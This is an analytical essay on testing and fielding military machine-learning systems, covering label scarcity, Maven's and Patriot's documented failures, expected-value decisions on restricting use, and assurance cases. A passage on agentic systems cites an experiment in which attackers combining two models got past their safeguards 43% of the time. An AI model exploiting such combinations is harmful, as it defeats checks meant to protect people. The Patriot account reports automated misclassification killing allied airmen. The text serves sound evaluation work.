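The predictions of some military models can be checked quickly. If a model predicts that a helicopter part will fail within 50 flying hours, the maintenance crew will know within 50 flying hours whether it was right. Checking a vehicle detector is harder because, to label an image correctly, someone has to see the vehicle from closer range or match it with another source, such as intercepted radio traffic. The vehicle may be in enemy-held territory, and it may have moved by the time anyone looks. If the force attacks it, the wreckage may be hard to identify or out of reach. Even when another source identifies the vehicle, secrecy may prevent that source's owners from telling the people who monitor the model.

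Labels also tend to come from alarms, because a force has more reason to investigate those than the vehicles its detector did not flag. In the earlier example with 100 military vehicles among 10,000, the detector flagged 293 vehicles and missed five military ones. By checking the alarms, analysts could learn that about a third were correct. To find one of the five missed vehicles, they would have to check the 9,707 unflagged ones, and at random this would take about 1,600 checks on average. Analysts who check only alarms can therefore notice an increase in false alarms but miss a rise in undetected military vehicles, which may be more dangerous.

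Analysts can label the field images, but they see the same blurred vehicles and decoys as the model, and their mistakes distort the measured error. The 2024 evaluations of Maven reportedly put human analysts at 84% accuracy. Suppose analysts with that accuracy check a detector that mislabels 5% of vehicles as military or civilian, and their mistakes are independent of the detector's. They will disagree with it on 0.05 × 84% + 0.95 × 16% = 19.4% of the vehicles, mostly because of their own mistakes, so the detector will look worse than it is. If the analysts and the detector mislabel the same decoys, it will look better than it is.

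When labels are scarce, which images to label depends on what the labels are for. Gruber and colleagues cite evidence that a model improves more when people label images its training has not prepared it for than when they label a random selection. Such a sample is unsuitable for measuring the error rate, because it contains too many difficult images. A force that wants to improve the model and also measure its error rate should set aside some of its labelling effort for randomly chosen images, including images in which the detector found nothing.

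### Whether monitoring and retraining can replace earlier evidence

A force might field a model on limited evidence and plan to correct it as problems appear. This is reasonable if errors are easy to notice and reverse, and frequent enough to measure. A tool that sorts maintenance reports meets these conditions, because a clerk who finds a report in the wrong folder can move it and record the mistake. If an analyst reviews every alarm from a vehicle detector and has time to check each one properly, the conditions hold for false alarms but not for missed vehicles, because a missed vehicle raises no alarm for the analyst to check.

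Even where monitoring works, errors accumulate before it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 vehicles a day, its error has risen from 3% to 20%, and the force obtains five random labels a day. By the time the force has 70 labels, two weeks later, the detector has misclassified about 2,800 vehicles instead of the expected 420. If each label takes ten days to arrive, the figure rises to about 4,800. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the force uses the output, because a wrong label on a map may waste only a few minutes, while a strike on a civilian truck cannot be undone.

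This approach is least suited to rare, severe errors. If a system fails catastrophically once in 1,000 uses, its record will look perfect until the first failure, which will come after 1,000 uses on average, and monitoring will record it only after the harm has happened. Monitoring will also miss a weakness that an enemy has found and is saving for an important attack, because the enemy has not yet used it.

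Retraining requires correct labels for the new conditions, and combat makes those labels scarce. Developers can let the old model label the new images, but the new model then learns the old one's mistakes. Retraining can also make a model perform worse on vehicle types missing from the added images, as it did in Shaya's experiments. A force that photographed only the most common vehicles in a theatre and retrained its model on them could cause this problem without noticing.

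A retrained model needs fresh tests. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes development as a cycle of gathering data, training, verification and deployment. Data gathered in operation go back to the start of this cycle, and verification is meant to supply the evidence needed before anyone builds the new model into a system. Fast retraining shortens the wait for a new version but doesn't supply that evidence.

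Monitoring also depends on evidence from before fielding. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas compares field error with error in the original conditions, so a baseline measured on near-duplicate images or on a test set the developer had tuned against would distort the comparison. Evaluators can replace the baseline with a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy, but then they need to know beforehand what accuracy the mission requires. Evaluators also need to know which errors the force can see in the field, because they must test before fielding for errors that the force cannot see, cannot reverse or will meet too rarely to measure.

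## What has followed when evaluation was too narrow

Armed forces seldom publish how a model performed in conditions that its testers had left out. Outsiders learn about these cases mostly from officials' remarks, leaked reports, journalists' interviews and inquiries into fatal accidents. Some known failures happened in trials, which are meant to find them, and others in operations, when people already depended on the system. In several cases, a difference between test data and operational data is only one possible cause.

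### A model that was wrong and confident

The clearest public example is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of it in 2021, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. When it had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor with an almost vertical view, it was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

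Simpson blamed the training data, and distribution shift is about as well established here as in any public military case. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell which of them caused the poor result. The 25% is also an official's round figure. Without a score for the original conditions or the number of images, nobody outside the programme can check it.

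Simpson considered the program's confidence more worrying than its low accuracy. The program was badly calibrated on the new data. If both percentages applied to its detections, a commander who received 100 of them would expect about 90 to be right, but only 25 would be.

A force may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little of anything else, as Defense One points out, so the obvious remedy of more varied training data may be hard to apply.

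All this happened in a test, and the purpose of testing is to find such weaknesses before fielding. Simpson did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing AI for detecting targets. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the model had scored 25% "in real conditions", although the original article describes only a test.

### Project Maven in new terrain and weather

Project Maven, the Pentagon's imagery programme, has the longest run of public accuracy figures. UAS Vision published an early account of a 2017 trial in the Middle East that used video from a small drone. Much of the later evidence comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a 2026 book on the project. Two reviews of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026), give figures. The Kyiv Independent repeats Bloomberg's published results for tanks.

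| Place or condition | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 2017, first days of the trial | About 60% of objects identified correctly | UAS Vision |
| Same trial, after just over a week and several updates | About 80% | UAS Vision |
| Somalia, first deployment | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
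| Tanks, various kinds of imagery | About 60% (soldiers: 84%) | The Kyiv Independent |
| Tanks in snow | 30% | The Kyiv Independent |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The Somalia result is precision, the share of detections that were correct. The 80% from the Middle East seems to be the share of objects that the software identified correctly. A detector that found most objects but also raised many false alarms could produce both results, so the table doesn't establish that Maven did worse in Somalia.

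Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Distribution shift probably caused the drop. To show this, testers would have to train a model on Philippine images and find that it did much better on the same test images, as *WILDS* did with satellite data. The drop to 30% in snow is harder to interpret. Tanks in snow may be harder for anyone to recognise, and the soldiers' 84% covers various kinds of imagery, so it doesn't show how well they do in snow.

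Experience in Ukraine supports the explanation that training data were missing. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a recorded interview, Manson recalls that in early 2022 the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then began to detect objects. They also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, because these no longer looked like the tanks in the training images. Of more than 1,500 algorithms available in 2021 and 2022, the programme kept about two dozen for Ukraine.

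*Point, click, destroy* reports that, despite retraining, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of an area 20 by 20 kilometres would give analysts 4,000 false detections to clear.

The enemy's countermeasures also reduce performance. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian maker of semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in massive offensives, where targets are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate, with no published test to support it. However, he has a commercial reason to claim better performance, and one would expect an enemy to camouflage its vehicles once it knows that drones are searching for them.

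According to War on the Rocks, the 60% figure for Maven's accuracy is still the latest made public. Weisgerber's *The US Military’s AI Can’t Find Targets On Its Own — Yet* reports that, nearly two years into the project, General Mike Holmes of the US Air Force said the algorithms were not yet as reliable as teams of people. The comparison with soldiers that Bloomberg published in 2024 also suggested that people were more reliable.

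Speed matters to a drone crew as well as accuracy. When American forces were about to launch one strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven detected the man in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. Software that is less accurate than an analyst overall may still be useful as a second check, provided that somebody has time to reject its mistakes.

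### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automated classification caused deaths before modern machine learning reached the battlefield. Patriot is an American air- and missile-defence system whose software sorts radar tracks into classes such as aircraft and ballistic missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, written for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) examined how these shootdowns came about.

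Conditions in Iraq were very different from those that suited Patriot's operating method. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described that method as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. This resembles label shift in machine learning, because real targets were far rarer than the method assumed.

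People who judged the Patriot system by different measures reached opposite conclusions. Two of the 11 engagements by American units were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the Army regarded as unacceptable. Green, an officer who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, defended the system in Stars and Stripes. He said that more than 15,800 sorties had flown over Iraq by mid-April and that 99.8% of them had not come under fire from their own side. Two out of 15,800 would actually leave 99.99%. The 18% and the 99.99% can both be right because there were so few enemy missiles compared with friendly flights.

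An evaluator who looked only at missile intercepts would have found nothing wrong with Patriot. The U.S. Army counted nine intercepts out of nine, and the more cautious Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the software was prone to misclassification, but software upgrades did not fully address the problem, and information about it did not reach operators' training or procedures. Mode IV, the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft, had also performed badly in many exercises. The board said it remained puzzled that this weakness never got enough support to be fixed properly.

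Patriot's designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which tasks the automation left to operators, or to whether people could reasonably perform them. Unit assessments rewarded routine drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

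The change in conditions is well documented, but its contribution to the failures is only probable. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and also cited weak communication between air-defence units. The Patriot case therefore supports testing with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft and realistic crews. It is even stronger evidence for requiring somebody to act on bad test results.

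### Failures that shift does not explain

Journalists often report that military autonomy failed in the real world without saying which part failed. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats off California using Lattice, autonomy software from the American defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and military personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* retells this from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* puts the number of failed boats at more than a dozen.

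The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but its routine follow-up report said that company representatives had misguided the military. In the report, four sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. The Journal's headline quotes the company's reply, "We do fail … a lot". This is a reasonable defence of failing in a trial, since a developer that never fails may be setting itself easy tests, but it does not answer the complaint about what the company's representatives had told the Navy.

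None of these accounts attributes the failure to unfamiliar data. Boats that reject their inputs could have a software or communications fault. A test of image recognition alone would have missed the problem, so the case supports testing whole systems more than it supports testing on shifted data.

Companies besides Anduril had similar troubles. Reuters reported that in a Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies made the two boats. Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, the captain of a support boat had ended up in the water. Manson describes what may be this earlier accident, in which a boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, overturned the towing boat and came towards its captain as he struggled in the water. The organisers stopped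 the test and devised new safety procedures.

Anduril's Altius drones reportedly failed in use in Ukraine, but the cause is just as unclear. According to TechCrunch, front-line soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024. Britain's Defence Ministry, which is buying more of them for Ukraine's navy, says the navy has expressed satisfaction. DroneXL (2025) reports that Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets. Both accounts could be true, because the navy's drones are for the Black Sea and the SBU's soldiers were fighting on land. Reuters reported that two Altius drones also failed in US Air Force tests in late 2025.

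On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the US military had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. Air Force Times, which summarised these accounts, reported that the Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation.

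The school was inside the perimeter of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall, built between 2013 and 2016, separated them. If the preliminary findings are right, nobody updated the building's database entry when its correct label changed. This resembles concept shift, except that the outdated information was in records people kept rather than in a trained model's parameters. Testing how well Maven recognises objects would not have revealed the problem. An evaluation of the whole targeting process could have, if it had measured how old the records were and how often someone checked them.

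### Distrust and over-trust

Brown and colleagues warned that a gap between predicted and actual performance would lead operators to distrust a system. Maven's first users in Somalia disconnected it. Manson explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software examined each video frame separately and could detect an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so its markings flickered. It also marked everything it recognised, including objects the analysts did not care about.

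A score based on single frames would have given little warning of this. If a detector finds a person in 80% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, it misses the person in about six frames every second. That is very frustrating to watch, even though the score may look acceptable in a table of results.

Maven's managers sent someone who understood drone-video analysis to work among the operators. They changed details such as the shape of the marking, because a solid blob could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder while an open box would not. The operators tried the system again, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. The lost trust could be regained, but this took an expert's time on site, and better accuracy alone might not have been enough.

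The problem with Patriot was that its operators trusted it too much. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, was concerned about their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traces this to a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question, encouraged by Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. He blames the crews less than he blames decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, because the crews had largely done what they were trained to do.

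Maven analysts and Patriot crews may have reacted so differently because Maven's errors were easier to see. They appeared on the screen all day, and analysts could see when a marked object was not there. Patriot's errors were rare, and crews had only seconds to decide and could not check by eye. If so, operators are most likely to trust a system too much when its errors are rare and hard to see, which is also when monitoring in the field is weakest.

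More recent evidence of over-trust is thin. Kraus recounts that one officer told Manson how he approved an algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession, saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have checked each one properly, or the algorithm may have been right. The anecdote doesn't include the error rate among the conclusions he accepted, so it shows only that he worked quickly.

### Redesign, and plans that depend on it

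After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. More than two decades after the system had entered service, the Army developed a new software package to correct many of the deficiencies and needed another operational test. Had the Army acted on the earlier test results, it could have made at least some of these changes before the two aircraft were shot down.

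Maven's developers have had to rework their models whenever the task changed. To adapt them for drones that hunt Chinese warships, the programme collected a large new set of images. In video demonstrations, the models could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Engineers also had great difficulty installing the models on drones from several makers, some of whom preferred their own software. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones.

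Some of this rework would have been necessary even with better evaluation of the earlier models, because images from a camera on a small boat differ from satellite images. The accounts also do not report what the work cost. They support the claim by Brown and colleagues that weak evaluation is followed by redesign, but they do not show how much money better evaluation would have saved.

Commanders can also come to count on capabilities that do not exist. The Defense Science Board reported that people tended to assume Patriot, radar aircraft and warships routinely shared their data and agreed on what each target was, but the links and software needed for this were "simply not there". A Patriot battery could be very much alone on the battlefield, and its commander could not rely on others to correct a wrong classification.

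A similar gap could open in the Pacific. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander there, has spoken publicly of using autonomous systems, among other forces, to hold off an invasion of Taiwan for about a month. The poor results so far would undermine that plan if it needed drones that recognise ships by themselves, but no public evidence establishes that it does, or that his staff are unaware of the limits. Planners also told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea, where a miss is likely to hit water, than in a city.

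### What stays secret

The public cases cannot give a failure rate, because nobody outside government knows how many systems worked. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, as is Maven's budget, and the Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Ukraine also has reason to keep failures secret, because admitting that a drone misses camouflaged vehicles would help Russia hide its vehicles.

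Secrecy also hides successes. A detector that finds launchers for a year without incident gives an investigative reporter little to write about, and its users have good reason not to reveal what it can detect. The successes that become public, such as the man in the bushes, are usually ones the programme's own people chose to tell. Kraus praises Manson's neutrality but says she may sometimes have been given a curated view.

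Three articles report the same set of tests, so the record looks fuller than it is. The Kyiv Independent and Air Force Times both take the comparison of 60% with 84% from Bloomberg, where Manson works, and War on the Rocks gives the same two numbers. The outlets also disagree on details, since one gives 30% for snow and another gives under 30% for bad weather or poor visibility in general.

Counts of targets do not show how often the software was right. With Maven's help, American staff passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine on their busiest day, but there is no public count of how many the software had identified correctly. In the Iran campaign, American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If 1% had hit the wrong thing, that would be 130 strikes, and 5% would be 650. There is no published figure for the campaign's actual error rate, or for how many of the errors began with a model.

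## When the evidence is enough to field, restrict or withhold

A force seldom knows a model's error rate under every operating condition, but it must still decide whether to field the model throughout the operating domain, restrict it to the part for which there is adequate evidence, or withhold it until specified evidence exists. Evidence is sufficient for a use if it makes that use a better choice than the alternatives, which include the current method, a narrower use and more testing. The same test results can therefore justify fielding a vehicle detector as an aid to image analysts but not as part of an autonomous weapon.

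American guidance partly reflects this. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual, operational testing varies with the model's role, and testers must evaluate the consequences of errors. *Measure*, part of the AI risk guidance from the US standards institute NIST, calls for developers to show that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, which each organisation has to set itself.

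### A worked decision

Suppose a force has tested its detector thoroughly in summer and may need it in a theatre where winter is coming. The shift to winter images may be harmless, or it may cause enough errors to mislead the crews. The invented values below measure how much better or worse off the force would be than with its current method, so withholding the detector is worth 0.

| | Shift is harmless | Shift is harmful | Expected value if the chance of harm is 30% |
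|---|---|---|---|
| Field everywhere | +10 | −60 | −11 |
| Restrict to tested conditions | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Fielding the detector everywhere has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 60 = −11, so the force should restrict it, even though the shift is probably harmless.

If p is the chance that the shift is harmful, fielding everywhere is worth

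10(1 − p) − 60p = 10 − 70p

This is above 0 when p is below 1/7 (14.3%), and above 6 when p is below 4/70 (5.7%). A force that can restrict the detector therefore needs much stronger evidence to field it everywhere than a force that can only field or withhold it. Restriction already yields 6 of the possible 10, so fielding everywhere would gain 4 more if the shift is harmless and lose 66 if it is harmful.

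### How likely harmful shift is

The 30% might be the product of two estimates. Planners might give a 60% chance that the force will still be in the theatre when snow falls, and evaluators a 50% chance that snow would make the detector's errors harmful. Another thousand summer images would not change either estimate, but tests on real images of snow might lower the second to 5%. The combined chance would then be 3%, and fielding everywhere would be the best choice, worth 7.9.

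The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the operational environment. These measures can reveal, for example, that the test set has no snow. They do not by themselves give the probability of harm, so someone still has to estimate it and explain the estimate.

### How severe an error is, and who can catch it

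The next table applies the same evidence to three uses of the detector, with a 30% chance of harmful shift in each. It also replaces the assumption that restricted use is risk-free with a 1% chance that the detector proves harmful even in the conditions where the force tested it.

| Use | Value if harmful | Field everywhere | Restrict | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images for analysts | −2 | +6.4 | +5.9 | 0 | Field everywhere |
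| Alerting crews to possible targets | −60 | −11 | +5.3 | 0 | Restrict |
| Selecting targets for an autonomous weapon | −1,000 | −293 | −4.1 | 0 | Withhold |

The values differ because a badly sorted image is easy to correct, unlike a mistaken strike. For the weapon, even a 1% chance of harm in familiar conditions outweighs the benefit of restricted use. The force would need better evidence about summer before considering use in winter.

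A person who catches errors in time reduces the harm. In the second use, suppose the −60 consists of the usual benefit of 10 minus a harm of 70. If crews catch 80% of the harmful errors, the harm falls to 14 and fielding everywhere is worth 5.8, slightly less than the 6 for restriction in the first table. If they catch 90%, it is worth 7.9. Fielding everywhere becomes the better choice when crews catch more than about 81%, so knowing that "a human reviews every alert" is not enough to decide between the two.

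Testers can measure the share of errors that people catch. The manual requires them to evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They could plant known errors among a crew's alerts, under the time pressure and workload of a real mission, and count how many the crew rejects. This test would not cover vehicles the system misses, because they produce no alert.

### How the system compares with the current method

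All these values are relative to the current method. The −60 means the detector would do that much worse in snow than analysts now do without it. If those analysts also misidentify many vehicles in snow, the difference might be only −20. Fielding everywhere would then be worth +1, which is better than withholding but still worse than restricting.

To find out, testers have to try both methods in the same conditions. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a study of American weapons testing, recommends using the existing system as a control. It describes a test plan that compared the Longbow Apache helicopter with the older Apache. Planners wanted a 90% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement in the probability of a hit, and accepted a 10% risk of finding an improvement that did not exist. This required about 325 opportunities to fire for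 each helicopter.

If more skilled crews use the new system in the comparison, it will look better than it is, so the council advises assigning crews at random or balancing them by skill. A detector is easier to compare than a helicopter because testers can give the same images to the software and to analysts, so differences in image difficulty don't bias the result.

### Whether the force can confine the use

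The +6 for restriction assumes that crews really do keep the detector to the conditions in which the force tested it. In the first table, the use outside those conditions is worth 4 if the shift is harmless and −66 if it is harmful, which averages −17. If a tenth of that use happens anyway, restriction is worth 6 − 1.7 = 4.3. If more than about 35% of it happens, restriction is worse than withholding. (This assumes that the harm is proportional to the amount of use.)

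An order not to use the detector in snow is easy to follow because everyone can see snow. But Hodge and colleagues point out that it is sometimes necessary to analyse the data to establish that a system has left its operating domain. For example, a crew can obey a rule against using the detector on "images unlike the training set" only if they have software that recognises such images.

Software that abstains on doubtful inputs restricts a model automatically, but the model then gives fewer answers. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this effect for classifiers outside the military. When 30% of requests fell outside the categories a classifier was built for, its precision, the share of its answers that were right, dropped to 75.3%. Correcting exactly for the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. The effect was worse when the correct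 answers themselves had changed. With a change of 5% severity, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of answers. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering. A force that expects a restricted detector to remain mostly as useful should therefore check how many inputs it would still answer.

### What further testing is worth

Suppose a perfect test could show whether winter will harm the detector. There is a 70% chance that it shows no harm, in which case the force fields the detector everywhere and gains 10, and a 30% chance that it shows harm, in which case the force restricts the detector and gains 6. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, compared with 6 without the test. The test is worth at most the difference, 2.8, and the force should not run it if its expense and delay together outweigh that.

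Real tests are sometimes wrong. The table below is for a test that wrongly flags 20% of harmless shifts as harmful and detects a varying share of the harmful ones.

| Share of harmful shifts the test detects | Chance of harm after a good result | Choice after a good result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.7% | Restrict | 0 |
| 90% | 5.1% | Field everywhere | 0.26 |
| 95% | 2.6% | Field everywhere | 1.25 |
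| 100% | 0% | Field everywhere | 2.24 |

A test that detects 80% of harmful shifts has no value here. Even if it finds no harmful shift, the chance of harm is still above 5.7%, and the force would restrict the detector anyway. Before paying for a test, a programme should ask which result would change its decision and how likely that result is.

Testing is worth more if the force cannot restrict the detector to certain conditions. The force would then withhold the detector at a 30% chance of harm, and a perfect test would raise the expected value from 0 to 7. If the force can restrict the detector, it can use the detector in summer conditions while testers collect images of snow, so it loses little by waiting for the result.

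The National Research Council recommends the same reasoning for weapons in general. Testers can pass an unsatisfactory system or send back a satisfactory one, and the costs of these two mistakes can differ dramatically. More testing makes both less likely, and is worthwhile as long as an additional test costs no more than it saves. The council rejects the simpler practice of giving testing a fixed percentage of a programme's budget. It also favours sequential tests where they are practical, such as running 40 trials and then deciding whether another 40 are needed.

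The US Army spent $10 million over six years testing camouflage patterns, according to *How much testing is enough?*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. This was 0.167% of the programme's life-cycle cost, which implies a total of about $6 billion. The value of the testing depends on whether it led the Army to a better pattern and on how many casualties that pattern prevented, not on its small share of the programme's cost.

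The council admits that its method is difficult to apply, since it may require comparing soldiers' lives with test budgets. But it observes that good procedures are usually not very sensitive to the exact values assigned to them. In the worked decision, with a 30% chance of harm, restriction remains the best choice whether the harmful outcome is valued at −4, −60 or −600, so officials who disagree widely about the severity of the harm could still agree on what to do.

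### When nobody can defend a probability

People may disagree about the chance of harm as much as about how serious it would be. An enemy may be preparing a decoy that no one has seen, and a planner who puts the chance of this at 10% may have no better reason than a colleague who says 50%. One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is best, a rule called maximin. In the first table, the worst outcomes are −60 for fielding, +6 for restricting and 0 for withholding, so the rule selects restriction.

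Maximin suits changes caused by an opponent better than changes in the weather, because an opponent will look for the condition in which the detector does worst. It also doesn't use probabilities, so a programme manager who favours fielding can't change the result by proposing a low probability of harm. Its weakness is that it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. If restriction were impossible, following maximin would mean withholding the detector even if the chance of harm were one in a million, and so giving up a nearly certain gain of 10.

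The result also depends on which outcomes people list. The table gives withholding a value of 0 in every case, which assumes that the current method is always adequate. Suppose instead that the current method might let an attack through, an outcome valued at −80, and that the force cannot restrict the detector. The worst outcome of withholding is then −80 and that of fielding is −60, so fielding is the maximin choice, however likely the −60 is. Opponents of a system can argue from the worst it could do, and supporters can use the same reasoning about the worst that could happen without it.

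Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. Fielding everywhere would fall short of that choice by at most 66, withholding by 10 and restricting by 4. This rule also favours restriction, but unlike maximin it counts the missed benefits of a model that would have worked.

Evaluators who cannot defend a single probability can often defend a range. If they agree that the chance of harm is between 10% and 40%, fielding everywhere is worth between +3 and −18. Restriction, worth +6, is better across that whole range, so they do not need to settle the exact figure. If the range is 2% to 20%, fielding everywhere is worth between +8.6 and −4, so restriction could be worse by up to 2.6 or better by up to 10. That seems a reasonable basis for restricting the detector while testers try to narrow the range, but the argument weakens if restriction would remove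 most of the benefit.

### Assurance cases

The calculation depends on a judgement about whether test results will hold in the field. An assurance case makes that judgement explicit through a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a process for building such cases in the US Department of Defense. Several of them work in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

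Every case in their framework has the same main claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The developers first describe the mission and the system, then break the main claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each needs and how reviewers will accept it. They test the system, fix problems and test again until the people responsible accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

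Suppose the claim is that the detector will find at least 90% of military vehicles in the winter theatre, and the evidence is that it found 95% of 2,000 vehicles in summer images. Even if the test result is sound, it supports the claim only if the detector works nearly as well on snow as on bare ground, so the developers have to write that assumption down. A reviewer can then ask what supports it. If nothing does, the developers can collect images of snow or narrow the claim to summer, which would restrict the detector to summer use. An ordinary test report might list the 95% beside the 90% requirement and mark it "met" without stating the assumption.

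*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains where such links can break. Testers collect evidence from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at selected points and with particular measures. Each of these must match operational use. For the detector, a programme may have compressed the model after the test to fit a drone's processor. The test images may come from the wrong season, or from only two altitudes. The test may also have counted vehicles in images when the mission is to find convoys in time.

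Richard and colleagues study agentic systems, in which language models choose their own sources and tools, remember earlier work and pass tasks to one another. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one called Agent Network, which is to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which agentic systems weaken. An agent that stores memories, for example, may behave differently a week after its test even if its software hasn't changed. They also cite an experiment in which testing two models separately did not show how safe they were in combination: each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's unsafe requests, but an attacker who combined the two succeeded 43% of the time.

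They conclude that the documented methods do not support broad claims about such systems. Narrower claims may become possible as the methods mature, such as that a system's results vary by no more than a stated amount when testers repeat the same task. They also want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and conditions under which the evidence expires. For the detector, these could include a new camera or the first snowfall.

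*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a distribution shift may leave a system safe but invalidate the calibration behind one of its thresholds. Suppose developers used summer data to set a detector to pass images to an analyst whenever its confidence is below 70%. When snow arrives, the summer data no longer support that threshold. If the assurance case records which claims depend on the threshold, the force can suspend only the uses that rely on those claims.

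Another benefit is that specialists see each other's evidence. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who check for familiar software weaknesses but not for altered images that fool the model, and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Each group could approve the system without noticing the risk that neither examines.

An assurance case can still be wrong. Its writers usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for support than for counterexamples, and a weak assumption can be hard to find in a long document. The framework does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk, and leaves developers to set the criteria by which others judge the case. By the framework's own account, programmes need more detail before they can apply it. It is a good way to find gaps in the argument connecting test data to operational data, but people still have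 to decide how much risk to accept when they find one.

### Pass marks and case-by-case judgement

A force could set a pass mark in advance, such as finding 90% of vehicles in every listed condition. A contractor then knows what to aim for, and evaluators can compare competing models on equal terms. A disappointing result is also harder to excuse afterwards.

This protection matters because the people involved have reasons to want approval. The National Research Council observed that programme managers earn promotion by getting systems to the next stage and tend to see deficiencies as problems to fix later. It knew of only four major programmes in the previous 12 years whose cancellation many observers attributed mainly to failure in operational testing. Others usually went back for repair and retesting. The council also suspected that contractors would leave more problems unsolved without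 a decision that could stop production.

But a pass mark can require more trials than a programme can run. In the council's example, a force plans to buy 1,000 missiles and expects 80% of them to come within lethal range. To estimate that share to within five percentage points with 90% confidence, testers would have to fire about 148 missiles, nearly 15% of the stock. Testing a software detector does not use it up, so large samples are more feasible. But testers still cannot collect large samples of rare targets, or of snow conditions in a country the force cannot enter.

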